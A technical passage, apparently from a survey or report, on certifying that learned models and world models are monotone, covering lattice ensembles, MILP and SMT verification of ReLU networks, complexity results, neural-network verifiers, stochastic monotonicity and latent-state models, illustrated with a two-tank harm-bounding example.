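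The choice of groups therefore matters. To choose them, Canini and colleagues train a small lattice on every pair of inputs (190 pairs for 20 variables) and compute ((b − a) − (d − c))² for each. This score is zero when the two inputs' effects simply add up, and a high score is a reason to put the pair in the same lattice.

An ensemble is monotone if all its lattices are monotone and their weights are non-negative. It can also be monotone without meeting these conditions, because a rise in one lattice can outweigh a fall in another. Merging the ensemble into a single lattice gives an exact test of monotonicity when the small lattices share their calibrators and the full lattice is small enough to write down. In one case with 14 inputs, Canini and colleagues merged 300 lattices with 153,600 parameters in total into an equivalent lattice with 16,384.

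Factored lattices keep all the variables together but restrict how they combine. Morioka, Louidor and Bakst (2021), in *Monotonic Kronecker-Factored Lattice*, replace the table with a product of one-dimensional curves,

c₁(x₁) × c₂(x₂) × … × c_D(x_D),

so 20 inputs with two points each take 40 numbers. The product is monotone if every curve is non-negative and rising. In a single product, raising one variable multiplies the output by the same factor whatever the other variables are. The law for tank 1, in which the two levels make separate contributions, therefore needs a sum of two products, (0.5x₁ + 20) × 1 and 1 × 0.3x₂.

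Morioka and colleagues prove that a sum of enough products can represent any multilinear lattice, but their general upper bound on the number needed is 524,288 for 20 inputs. To guarantee monotonicity, they require each product to be monotone, which excludes some monotone functions no matter how many products are summed. One example is a function where harm occurs when at least two of three tanks are high. If the sum is equal at two ordered corners, each monotone product must be equal there too. Each product that varies would therefore need one value at the four harmless corners and another at the four harmful ones, and no product of one-dimensional curves has that pattern.

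These restrictions did not reduce accuracy on the census task, for which Morioka and colleagues used 14 inputs. One product with 226 parameters was right on 86.05% of test cases, while full lattices with 16,552 parameters were right on 85.51% with multilinear interpolation and 85.72% with simplex interpolation. However, this result on income data is weak evidence about physical systems, where the model may have to capture a dangerous combination of several variables.

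### Lattices as transition and harm models

Lattices suit systems with a few named state variables. Each stored number is then a prediction that an engineer can test, such as "with both tanks full, tank 1 will be at 100 cm in a minute". The engineer can set the rig to that state, or run a simulator from it, and correct the number if it is wrong. Deep lattice networks lose much of this advantage because the inputs to their inner lattices are learned mixtures of the original variables.

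The two-corner test for a forward-invariant domain is also easy, because a monotone lattice that covers the domain already has the values at the lower and upper corners in its table. A few more inequalities in training could force the model to pass the test, but that might hide a real danger. With the stronger pump, tank 1 overflows when the system starts at the upper corner, and a model whose predicted storage is capped at 100 would not show the overflow.

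Lattices cover only a bounded domain (*Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression*, 2021), so inputs outside the grid need a separate rule. You et al. move each of these inputs to the nearest end of its range. This preserves order, but a harm model whose grid ends at 100 cm then predicts the same harm at 150 cm as at 100 cm.

Rare states inside the grid are a subtler problem, because the corner argument relies on the model's output at an extreme state that may hardly appear in the records. Gupta and colleagues trained a lattice with 12 inputs to rank YouTube videos, with and without the monotonicity constraint. The unconstrained lattice was about half a percentage point more accurate on recorded clicks, but the monotone lattice did better in live tests, which ranked all videos and not only those that had ranked highly before. They suggest that the unconstrained lattice gained accuracy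 where data were dense by violating the order where data were sparse.

However, the constraint gives only limited protection. If the records contain no state in which both tanks are nearly full, the constraint only requires the value stored for that state to be at least as high as the values for neighbouring states where the tanks are less full. Suppose harm is 10 when either tank alone is full and 50 when both are. A monotone lattice could store 10 for the state where both are full, and the resulting bound would be far too low. The correct value has to come from physics or a simulator.

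There is little evidence about lattices as transition functions. The experiments by Gupta, Canini, You, Morioka and their colleagues concern tasks such as ranking, matching and classification, not dynamics or control. Among recent work, *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) comes closer because it forecasts several steps ahead. But it requires that cumulative probabilities never fall as the threshold rises, which is different from requiring that forecasts preserve order in the present state.

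## Checking a trained network with MILP and SMT solvers

Building monotonicity into a network limits what the network can represent or increases the size it needs. The alternative is to train an ordinary network and then check the whole domain for order violations with a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. If the solver proves that no violations exist, the network is monotone.

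Researchers published two ways of doing this in 2020. Liu and colleagues check whether the network has a negative slope anywhere. Sivaraman, Farnadi and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), check whether any pair of inputs violates the order. A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show both:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 1.5 ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2.

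This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then falls to 0.5 at x = 2. The inputs 1 and 2 therefore form an order violation of size 0.5.

### Looking for a negative slope

In a network with one hidden layer, a ReLU that is off adds nothing to the slope, and one that is on adds a fixed amount, its input weight times its output weight. Let zᵢ be 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. If unit i has output weight aᵢ and weight wᵢₖ on input k, the slope in input k is

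Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢₖ zᵢ.

Finding the lowest slope means choosing the z's, but some combinations never occur. In the example, the second unit is never on while the first is off. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which optimizes a linear objective when some variables must be whole numbers, can exclude the impossible combinations. Let s be the weighted sum that enters a unit, including its constant, and let l and u be lower and upper limits on s over the domain. Each unit then needs three constraints:

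s ≤ u z

s ≥ l (1 − z)

z is 0 or 1.

If s is positive, the first line forces z to be 1. If s is negative, the second line forces z to be 0. When s is zero, z can take either value, so the solver checks the slopes on both sides of a crease. This can occasionally cause a false alarm, for example when a crease lies on the edge of the domain, but it cannot cause a false pass.

In the example, the sums are x, which lies between 0 and 2, and x − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. The problem is therefore to minimize z₁ − 1.5z₂ subject to

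x ≤ 2z₁ and x ≥ 0

x − 1 ≤ z₂ and x − 1 ≥ −(1 − z₂).

The second unit can't be on alone, which would give a slope of −1.5, because z₁ = 0 forces x to be 0 and z₂ = 1 requires x to be at least 1. The lowest possible slope is therefore −0.5, with both units on, so the network fails. If we lower the weight from 1.5 to 1, the slope with both units on is 0 and no other feasible combination gives a lower one, so the network passes, and its output rises to 1 and stays there.

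A MILP solver uses branch and bound instead of trying every combination of z values. It first lets each z take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy but allows slopes that the network never has. For the corrected network, the minimum slope in this relaxed problem is −0.5, at x = 1 with z₁ = 0.5 and z₂ = 1. The solver then splits the problem on one of the z's, here z₁. If z₁ = 1, the slope is 1 − z₂, which is at least 0. If z₁ = 0, then x = 0, which forces z₂ to be 0 as well, and the slope is 0. The slope is never negative in either branch, so the network passes the check.

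At every stage the solver has a lower bound on the slope, so we can stop it early. If the bound is zero or more, the network is monotone, even if the solver has not found the minimum. If the bound is negative and the solver has not found an actual negative slope, we don't know whether the network is monotone. Liu and colleagues considered exact solutions impractical with about 1,000 binary variables. With 100 hidden units, their check took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. They also extended it to smooth activation functions by replacing the slope of each function with a step function that bounds it, which requires more binary variables.

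### Looking for a violating pair

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a logical formula about, for example, real-number inequalities has a solution. A ReLU with incoming sum s and output y takes two lines:

if s > 0, then y = s

if s ≤ 0, then y = 0.

Sivaraman and colleagues write out the network twice in this way, once for an input x and once for an input x′. To check monotonicity in input i, they add three conditions:

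xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ

xₖ = x′ₖ for every other input k

f(x) > f(x′).

A solution is an order violation, which anyone can confirm by running the network on both inputs. If the solver proves there is no solution, the network is monotone in input i. In the example, x = 1 and x′ = 2 is a solution because the output falls from 1 to 0.5. After we lower the weight to 1, no solution exists.

When the input domain is a box, it is enough to check each input separately. We can move from any state to a higher one by raising one input at a time, and if the output is lower at the end, it must have fallen during one of these steps.

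A MILP solver can also look for pairs. It needs the output of each ReLU as well as its on-off state, which takes four inequalities:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ s

y ≤ u z

y ≤ s − l (1 − z).

When z = 1, the second and fourth lines force y to equal s, and when z = 0, the first and third force y to be 0. Liu and colleagues use this encoding to check a single input by finding the highest output among all inputs below it.

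The lowest slope measures how steeply the output can fall, but for a bound on harm, how far it can fall matters more. For example, a slope of −100 over a range of 0.001 lowers the output by only 0.1. If no violation in a harm function is larger than 0.5, then the harm at the upper corner plus 0.5 is still a valid bound for the whole box. Sivaraman and colleagues find the largest violation with an SMT solver that also optimizes.

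### Deeper networks

With several hidden layers, the slope is a sum over paths from the input to the output, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is on. Each path's term therefore includes a product of z's, which a linear program does not allow, so each path needs its own variable. Three hidden layers of 20 units have 8,000 paths. Liu and colleagues expected the solvers of 2020 to fail on a network of this size within an hour.

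Searching for pairs avoids this growth because it needs only one on-off choice per unit. Two copies of the same network have 120 units in total, so they need 120 choices. The problem can still be hard, but adding a layer adds to the number of choices instead of multiplying it.

Liu and colleagues instead cut the network into blocks of two layers and check each block with the slope method. If every block is monotone, so is the network, but a monotone network can still fail the check. For example, if two successive blocks each compute 1 − x on inputs between 0 and 1, the network computes x, which is monotone, but both blocks fail. To avoid this, they train every block to be monotone.

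This is still less restrictive than forbidding negative weights. One of their networks was monotone even though 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from the ordered inputs to the output had a negative product of weights, so checking the signs of its weights could not have shown that it was monotone.

### Training until the check passes

An ordinary network is likely to fail the check, so Liu and colleagues alternate between training and checking. They add a penalty to the training objective, the average over the domain of

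Σₖ max(0, −slope in input k)²,

where the sum covers the inputs that should be ordered. They estimate the average from 1,024 random points, which they draw afresh at every training step. If the trained network fails the check, they multiply the weight of the penalty by ten and train again. They also had to add a small margin to the penalty, because without it the lowest slope always came out slightly below zero.

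A penalty of zero on the sampled points does not prove that the network preserves order between them. Suppose a network has ten inputs and violates the order only in a region that covers a tenth of each input's range. That region is one ten-billionth of the domain. Ten thousand training steps would sample about ten million points, and the chance that any of them falls in the region is about 1 in 1,000. The corner argument uses the model's output at an upper corner, and the area around that corner is a region of this kind.

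A network that passes the check can still be inaccurate, since a constant function would pass. Liu and colleagues therefore compared their networks' accuracy with that of other monotone models on four data sets. Their networks were right on 68.8% of test cases for COMPAS and 65.2% for loan defaults, compared with 67.9% and 65.1% for deep lattice networks. In predicting how many comments a blog post would get, their networks had an error of 0.158, compared with 0.161 for deep lattice networks.

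The largest apparent gain was on chest X-rays, where accuracy was 66.3% against 65.4%. But Liu and colleagues retrained the network that extracts image features only for their own method, and without that retraining its accuracy was 62.3%. Several designs that are monotone by construction have since scored slightly higher on COMPAS, so checking an ordinary network no longer has a clear advantage in accuracy on these tasks.

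### Correcting the output for each query

Sivaraman and colleagues' tool, COMET, can also make predictions monotone without retraining the network, by running a solver for each prediction. Given an input x, the solver searches all inputs at or below x that have the same unordered features, and returns the highest output it finds. The resulting function, called the upper envelope, is monotone even if the original network is not, because raising x only adds inputs to the search.

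The lower envelope is the lowest output among the inputs at or above x. In the example, the upper envelope rises to 1 and the lower envelope rises to 0.5, and both stay constant after that. The function halfway between the two envelopes is as close to the original as a monotone function can be, measured by the largest error. COMET uses whichever envelope fits the training data better. A bound on harm must use the upper envelope, because the lower one can be below the harm the network predicts.

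When several inputs are ordered, the solver must vary them together to correct an output. An appendix to *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* shows that varying them one at a time can create new violations. To make its example concrete with made-up outputs, suppose the network's output is 10 at (3, 3), 8 at (1, 5), 6 at (7, 2), and less than 6 at (3, 5) and (7, 5). A search that lowers one input at a time from (3, 5) finds (3, 3), so the corrected output is 10. From (7, 5), the best it can find is (1, 5), so the corrected output there is 8. This creates a new violation, since (7, 5) is higher than (3, 5) but gets a lower output. A joint search from (7, 5) would have found (3, 3) and returned 10. Varying one input at a time is enough when looking for any violating pair, because both points can move, but when correcting an output, one point is held fixed.

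The table shows Sivaraman and colleagues' results on four data sets, using networks with three layers of 12 or 16 units. The second column gives the share of test cases that form a violation with some other input. The last column gives the results when a round of retraining comes before the correction.

| Data set (ordered inputs) | Cases with a violation | Original network | Corrected | Retrained and corrected |
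|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy (weight, engine size, power) | 54.7% | error 9.33 | error 9.63 | error 8.81 |
| House prices (crime rate) | 16.5% | error 14.37 | error 14.02 | error 11.07 |
| Heart disease (blood pressure, cholesterol) | 98.9% | 85% right | 85% right | 86% right |
| Income (hours worked) | 19.6% | 84% right | 84% right | 84% right |

Test accuracy is a poor measure of monotonicity, as the heart disease network shows. Of the patients in the test set, 98.9% were part of a violation, yet removing all the violations left the accuracy unchanged. A patient counts even if the violation is tiny or the other input describes a patient who could not exist, so the high percentage does not mean that the network was badly wrong.

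To retrain the network, the tool uses the solver to find the worst violations involving each training example, then adds them to the training data with labels that smooth out the reversal. This reduced the number of test cases with violations by 62% on average but usually left some, so a guarantee still required the envelope.

On the fuel economy data, finding the largest violating pair for a single ordered input took 48 minutes. Correcting one prediction took a few seconds, because the solver fixed one point in the pair and varied only the ordered inputs of the other. The time grew with network size, and the largest network tested had 384 hidden units.

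Even a few seconds of solver time may be too long when someone needs a prediction. In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), one reviewer objected that the solver might not finish in a reasonable time, which would partly cancel the guarantee. Another thought the method was mainly useful for offline work with no time limit.

Another objection is that, when bounding harm, a solver that runs for every query can find the highest harm in the sensor box directly. This requires no monotonicity, and the bound is at least as tight as the upper envelope, because the envelope also covers states below the box. Monotonicity saves work only if the solver runs once, in advance.

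### How hard the problem is

Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but proving that none exists is at least as hard as proving that a Boolean formula has no solution. Unless P = NP, no method can decide monotonicity for every ReLU network in time polynomial in the network's size.

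Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a short construction that shows why. Take a logical formula made of m conditions, each satisfied if at least one of three true-or-false statements holds. Build a ReLU network with one input per logical variable that counts the satisfied conditions, and let

g(z) = ReLU(count − (m − 1)).

This is 1 if an assignment z satisfies all m conditions and 0 if it fails any of them. Fractional inputs do not help, because none gives a higher count than the true-or-false assignment it rounds to. Now add an input t between 0 and 1 and let

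M(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t).

If the formula has no solution, g is zero everywhere, so M is also zero everywhere and therefore monotone. If the formula has a solution z, then raising t from 0 to 1 at that z lowers M from 1 to 0. The network grows only in proportion to the formula, so it is quick to build. A fast test of whether M is monotone in t would therefore also be a fast test of whether the formula has a solution.

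Limiting the depth does not remove the difficulty in general. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking whether a network's outputs stay within a given set is co-NP-hard even with two layers. Checking monotonicity is harder still for networks with sigmoid activations. Wurm shows that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers, and suggests that this is why existing checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or are not guaranteed to reach an answer.

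These results describe the worst case, and a network trained on physical data need not resemble one built from a logical formula. The number of inputs also matters. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) checks monotonicity exactly by visiting every linear piece of the network and reading the signs of its coefficients, which also shows where any violations are. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units and two inputs, as for the two tanks, has at most 5,051 pieces, which a computer can visit quickly. With ten inputs, the limit is about 19 trillion. *Hyperlyve* (2026), which certifies the stability of control systems by a similar enumeration, reports that listing the pieces takes most of the computation.

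### Verifiers in 2026

The run times from 2020 are now mainly of historical interest, because both groups used general-purpose solvers. The leading tools today are built for neural networks and run on graphics processors. They start with bounds that are quick to compute and split the problem only where those bounds are too loose.

The range of each unit's incoming sum can be used to bound the network's slope quickly. A ReLU has a slope of 1 throughout a region if its sum is always positive there, and 0 if its sum is always negative. Any other ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1. In the example, the first unit's sum is positive throughout the domain and the second's may have either sign, so the network's slope is between −0.5 and 1. With the weight lowered to 1, the range is 0 to 1, and the network passes without any splitting.

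In a deep network, ranges computed this way soon become too wide to be useful. Linear relaxation keeps them narrower by bounding each unit with linear functions of its inputs instead of fixed numbers. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) applies this idea to the Jacobian and tests it on a network that predicts income from census records. For inputs near each of 100 people's test records, it checks whether predicted income always rises or always falls with each of five inputs, including age, education and hours worked. The method proved monotonicity in more cases than RecurJac, an earlier method. These results hold only near the tested records, but the corner argument needs monotonicity over the whole domain.

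*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes how verifiers combine relaxation with branch and bound. If a unit's incoming sum s lies between −1 and 1, the relaxation allows any output up to the straight line from 0 at s = −1 to 1 at s = 1. At s = 0 it therefore allows outputs up to 0.5, although the true output is 0. Splitting the problem into the cases s ≤ 0 and s ≥ 0 removes this error, because the ReLU is linear in each. The hard part is choosing which units to split, since each split can double the work.

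Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a tool of this kind, α,β-CROWN, came first in the field's annual competition. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. One of the competition's standard tests is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 units, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Checking a property of these networks originally took between seconds and days, and some checks never finished. The organizers now allow 116 seconds for each check. On larger image networks, α,β-CROWN failed to settle about 5% of 60,000 properties within 1,000 seconds each.

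Most of these properties involve only one run of a network, whereas monotonicity compares two. Bounding the two runs separately ignores how their inputs are related. Even for f(x) = x on inputs between 0 and 2, separate bounds show only that each output is between 0 and 2, which doesn't rule out the higher input producing the lower output. A relational verifier avoids this problem by also bounding the difference between the two runs at every unit. In this example, f(x′) − f(x) equals x′ − x, so if x′ − x is never negative, neither is f(x′) − f(x).

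Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, split the problem on the sign of these differences. They test whether similar inputs always produce similar outputs. This property is different from monotonicity, but checking it also involves comparing two runs of the network. The table shows how many cases an earlier method, RaVeN, settled by relaxation alone and how many more they settled by splitting.

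| Networks | Units | Time limit | Cases | Settled by relaxation | Added by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 305 | 7 minutes | 230 | 42 | 67 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 10 minutes | 156 | 31 | 54 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 10 minutes | 156 | 23 | 27 |
| Small photographs | 4,862 | 30 to 120 minutes | 158 | 10 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 30 to 120 minutes | 117 | 9 | 33 |

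More than half of the 817 cases remained unsettled. For the image networks, each case covered only inputs close to a single image. Comparing two runs over a whole domain is therefore still difficult for networks of a few hundred units, and a transition function needs such a check for every output. Checking monotonicity may be somewhat easier than settling these cases, because the sign of the difference between the two inputs is known in advance.

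Tool support for such questions is improving. The competition's new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, can describe properties that involve several copies of a network, which the old format could not. The 2026 benchmarks include one on the monotonicity of the ACAS Xu networks.

Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a computer runs the network with rounded ones, so a network whose lowest slope is proved to be exactly zero can still violate the order slightly in practice. Requiring every slope to exceed a small margin gives some protection, but it also rules out harm functions that are flat throughout a safe region, such as the one for tank 2. For these functions, it is better to tolerate violations up to a small size and add that size to the bound.

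Verifiers also contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, fourth-placed NeuralSAT gave 94, and an early prototype called Agate gave 955. A solver's report that it found no violation therefore doesn't prove that none exists. Some researchers are working on verifiers that also produce a checkable proof, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

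## Whether a learned world model can be certified monotone

The easiest world model to certify is a deterministic network whose state is a list of named quantities, such as the water levels in 20 tanks. Certification is harder if the network's predictions are random, and harder still if its state consists of unnamed numbers learned in training.

### One sign check per entry

A transition function with n state variables is monotone if none of its n outputs falls when any of its n inputs rises. To verify this, a solver finds the minimum of each of the Jacobian's n² entries over the whole domain and checks that it isn't negative. For 20 tanks, that means 400 checks, and a harm function of the same variables adds 20. If each took four seconds, the longest time Liu and colleagues reported for a network with 100 hidden units, all 420 would take 28 minutes on one machine, or less if several machines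 shared them.

Including actions does not increase the number of checks, because the solver treats the pump rate or valve setting as another unknown, so each check covers every action. This is enough because the corner argument compares runs that take the same actions.

If the network predicts a change and adds it to the current state, the test must account for the addition. An extra centimetre in one tank may lower that tank's predicted change by up to a centimetre, but it must not lower the predicted change in any other tank.

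A certificate for one step covers any number of steps if the domain is forward-invariant, meaning that a step from inside the domain never leaves it. This follows by the same induction as in the corner argument, and two evaluations of the certified function are enough to check forward invariance. Certifying a single step matters because a prediction 1,000 steps ahead amounts to a network 1,000 times as deep, which no solver could check as a whole.

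When a check fails, the solver returns a state where the slope is negative, and an engineer can find out whether the reversal is real or comes from noise in the data. A network with small violations can still give a valid bound. If no output violates the order by more than ε, then x ≤ u implies f(x) ≤ f(u) + ε in every coordinate, so adding ε to every coordinate of the upper run after each step keeps it above all the others. For a network with the same slopes as the tank law, adding 0.1 cm a minute raises the upper run by at most 0.5 cm in the long run, because a fifth of any excess drains away each minute. In a system that amplifies differences, the additions would grow too. To find ε, the solver has to vary all the inputs together, since several small falls can add up between one state and a higher one.

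### Models that read past states

Many models predict the next state from the last q states, so the whole window of q states counts as the state. At each step the new prediction enters the window, the oldest state drops out, and the rest move back one place. This shift preserves order, so only the prediction needs checking. With n variables, that takes n × qn sign checks, or 44,100 for the larger of the two systems that Wang and colleagues modelled, with 21 variables and a window of 100 states.

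A more serious problem is that a window can destroy monotonicity that the real system has. Suppose tank 2 has no sensor. The last two levels in tank 1 are still enough to predict its next level exactly, because the latest change in tank 1 reveals how much water tank 2 held. Eliminating x₂ from the tank equations gives

next x₁ = latest x₁ − 0.16 × previous x₁ + 10.

The coefficient of the previous level is negative because, for a given latest level, a higher previous level means that less water arrived from tank 2, so tank 2 must have been lower. An accurate model of this window therefore cannot preserve order, even though the tanks themselves do.

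This need not happen when the window contains complete states, because the latest state then determines the next one. Wang and colleagues write the next state as a weighted average,

p₁ f(x now) + p₂ f(f(x one step ago)) + …,

with non-negative weights that add to 1. Every term is a correct prediction of the same state and is monotone if f is, so a window model can be both exact and monotone.

A recurrent model replaces the window with a memory that it updates at every step, and the update must preserve order too. Standard designs do not ensure this. A gated recurrent unit, for example, computes its new memory as a weighted average of the old memory and new content, and the input also sets the weights. If the old memory is 10, the new content is 2, and a higher input raises the weight on the new content from 0.1 to 0.5, the new memory falls from 9.2 to 6. Such reversals can accumulate over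 time.

*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* avoids this by keeping only two numbers in memory. One is a moving average that gives recent inputs more weight, and the other is the highest value so far. Both are monotone in every past input, and so is the risk score the model computes from them. On synthetic data, this kind of memory reproduced moving averages with any rate of decay almost perfectly (rank correlations above 0.996). It did worse on the longest unbroken run above a threshold (0.924) and much worse on a statistic that depends only on the early part of the history (0.628). Adding a purpose-built monotone statistic to the memory fixed each failure. The model outputs a score rather than a next state, but a transition function could use the same kind of memory.

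### Random transitions

Many world models return a probability distribution over next states. Such a model is stochastically monotone if a higher state makes every upper-closed set at least as likely:

P(next state in U, starting from x) ≤ P(next state in U, starting from y)

whenever x ≤ y and U is upper-closed. This is one of the equivalent definitions in *Strong Stationary Duality for Möbius Monotone Markov Chains* (2011).

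Expected harm is then monotone in the starting state. If harm comes in whole units, its expected value is

P(harm ≥ 1) + P(harm ≥ 2) + P(harm ≥ 3) + …

Each term is the probability of landing in a danger zone. When harm is monotone, its danger zones are upper-closed, so no term falls when the starting state rises. Measuring harm in finer units extends the argument to any non-negative harm.

The argument also works over several steps. *Compressibility and Stochastic Stability of Monotone Markov Chain* (2024) defines a chain as monotone if averaging any monotone function over the next state gives a monotone function of the current state. Expected harm after one step is a monotone function of the state, so expected harm after two steps is too, and so on. By the same induction, the chance that harm exceeds a limit at some point within k steps never falls as the starting state rises.

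The upper corner now bounds averages and probabilities but not individual runs, so a lucky run from the upper corner can end below an unlucky run from a lower state. To use the bound, an engineer has to simulate many runs from the upper corner and allow for sampling error.

The simplest way to certify a random model is to write it as F(x, w), where w is the noise, and check that F is monotone in x for every value of w. The solver treats w as an unknown, as it does actions. If F passes, two runs that share the same noise stay in order, so the model is stochastically monotone. This also covers dropout, which estimates uncertainty by switching off random units in the network. If the network is monotone whichever units are off, as the two-number recurrent model is, the random model is monotone too.

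A model can be stochastically monotone and still fail this check. *Stochastic monotonicity and realizable monotonicity* proves this with an example of four distributions, but also shows that the two properties coincide when the next states lie on a single scale. The table shows a stochastically monotone model that fails the check, using two tanks that are each either low or high. Both outcomes in each row are equally likely.

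| Present state | Next state |
|---|---|
| Both low | Both low, or only tank 1 high |
| Only tank 1 high | Both low, or both high |
| Only tank 2 high | Only tank 1 high, or only tank 2 high |
| Both high | Only tank 1 high, or both high |

Comparing the rows shows that starting from a higher state never makes the next state less likely to fall in an upper-closed set. Suppose the same noise drove all four rows and preserved their order. When it takes "both low" to "only tank 1 high", it must take "only tank 1 high" to "both high", so "both high" must stay where it is. When it leaves "both low" unchanged, it must also leave "only tank 2 high" unchanged, because that row's other outcome is already used up in the first case. "Both high" must then go to a state in which tank 2 is high, so it must again stay where it is. But in the table "both high" stays only half the time, so no such noise exists.

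### Gaussian predictions

A common design predicts a normal (Gaussian) distribution, with one output for the mean and another for the standard deviation. Certifying only the mean is not enough. Suppose a low state gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a higher state gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The set of values above −3 is upper-closed, but its probability falls from 0.999 to 0.977 as the state rises, because the larger standard deviation puts more probability far below the mean.

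The reverse pattern is worse for a bound on harm. If the lower state leads to a mean of 0 and a deviation of 2, and the higher state to a mean of 1 and a deviation of 1, the chance of exceeding 4 is 2.3% from the lower state and 0.13% from the higher one. The upper corner would understate the danger by a factor of 17. This can happen if the model's predictions are less certain for low states than for high ones.

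*Stochastic Orderings of Multivariate Elliptical Distributions* (Yin, 2019) shows that two normal distributions of a single variable are ordered if and only if their means are ordered and their standard deviations are equal. Since every state in a box is below the upper corner, the standard deviation must be the same throughout the box, though it can still depend on the action.

Physical limits sometimes rescue a model whose deviation varies. Suppose the deviation is always 10% of the mean and the model replaces negative water levels with zero. The next level is then

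mean × max(0, 1 + 0.1w),

where w is a draw from the standard normal distribution. For any w, this never falls as the mean rises, so the model passes the shared-noise check.

A weaker order is enough if harm is convex as well as monotone, meaning that each extra centimetre does at least as much harm as the one before. In this order, called the increasing convex order, one distribution is below another if it gives every increasing convex function a lower or equal expected value. For a single normal variable, Yin reports that this holds exactly when neither the mean nor the standard deviation falls from the first distribution to the second. In the first example, where both rise, the expected excess over zero rises from 0.40 to 1.40. With several variables and independent errors, the order holds if no mean or standard deviation falls. The number of centimetres above a safety line is a convex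 harm, but damage that stops at a maximum is not, and neither is the probability of crossing the line.

The convex-order argument extends to several steps only if expected harm after one step is also a convex function of the state. This holds if the mean and the deviation are both increasing, convex functions of the state. ReLU networks with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions, which is usually a drawback but here ensures the required convexity.

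### Finite state spaces

If the model has a finite number of states ranked in a single order, stochastic monotonicity is easy to check from the table of transition probabilities. For each level, the summed probability of ending at that level or higher must never fall as the starting state rises. *Strong Stationary Duality for Möbius Monotone Markov Chains* confirms that for states ordered this way, this simpler condition is equivalent to the one with upper-closed sets.

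The table shows a tank with three levels and a drain that opens when the level is high.

| Present level | To low | To medium | To high | Medium or higher | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The model isn't monotone because the chance of ending at medium or higher falls from 0.8 to 0.5 between the second and third rows. Checking a model with N levels takes (N − 1)² comparisons, or 9,801 for 100 levels.

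With several variables, many states are incomparable, and the number of upper-closed sets grows very fast. Two tanks with ten levels each have 184,756 of them, and three tanks have about 10³⁴. Listing them is unnecessary, because a 1965 theorem by Volker Strassen implies that two distributions are ordered exactly when the lower can be turned into the higher by moving probability only upwards. A linear program can check whether this is possible. Solving one for each pair of neighbouring states is enough, which means 2,700 programs for the three tanks.

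### Learned hidden states

Many world models learn from images and have no named variables. Danijar Hafner and colleagues' Dreamer agents, for example, practise inside a learned world model of this kind. An encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called the latent state, a transition function predicts the next latent state, and a readout turns latent states into predicted rewards or images. *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models* (2025) points out that training aims only to reduce the gap between predicted and actual observations, so the latent numbers often have no direct physical meaning.

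They have no natural order either, because different coordinates can give identical predictions. Instead of the two water levels, a network might store their total, z₁ = x₁ + x₂, and their difference, z₂ = x₂ − x₁. The tank law becomes

next z₁ = 0.8 z₁ + 20

next z₂ = 0.2 z₂ − 20.

This transition function is monotone. The readout for tank 2 is monotone too, because the tank's level is (z₁ + z₂)/2. But the encoder is not monotone, because more water in tank 1 lowers z₂.

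If the encoder, the transition function and the readout are all monotone, so is their composition, and one run from the highest possible observation bounds the harm for every lower one. In the example with totals and differences, the non-monotone encoder loosens the bound on harm after one minute from 3 to 5. When tank 1 holds 40 to 60 cm and tank 2 holds 20 to 30 cm, the total is between 60 and 90 and the difference is between −40 and −10. The upper corner of this latent box corresponds to 50 cm in tank 1 and 40 cm in tank 2, which is outside the sensor's range. The looser bound is valid only because we could work out the range of each latent number by hand. For a deep encoder, a verifier would have to compute these ranges.

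Image encoders are rarely monotone in a useful way. The natural order on images ranks one above another if every pixel is at least as bright. When a float rises in a tank, some pixels get brighter and others get darker, so the images before and after are incomparable, and a monotone encoder could give the higher float a lower number. The same tank is brighter in every pixel at noon than at dusk, so a monotone encoder for the water level could never output a lower level at noon, even if the tank had drained a little. A thermal camera fixed on a battery is an exception, because each pixel is a temperature and more heat doesn't lower any of them.

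A modeller could also look for an order after training. Sontag describes orders defined by a cone, a set of directions that count as upwards, where x ≤ y when y − x lies in the cone. The modeller would search for a cone that the transition function preserves and along which harm rises. Some latent dynamics have no such cone. If each step rotates the latent state by 60 degrees, three steps reverse every direction, so any upward direction would also have to be downward.

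Standard parts of large networks make certification harder. Layer normalization subtracts the average of a group of units from each of them, so raising one unit lowers the others. Before rescaling, it turns 1, 2 and 3 into −1, 0 and 1, but 1, 2 and 6 into −2, −1 and 3. Attention, which most large video models use, has a similar effect because its weights add to 1, so putting more weight on one part of the input leaves less for the rest. The second and third versions of Dreamer use a gated recurrent unit for memory and sample part of the latent state from unordered categories. A model with these parts can't be certified monotone from its design, though it may still preserve some order after training.

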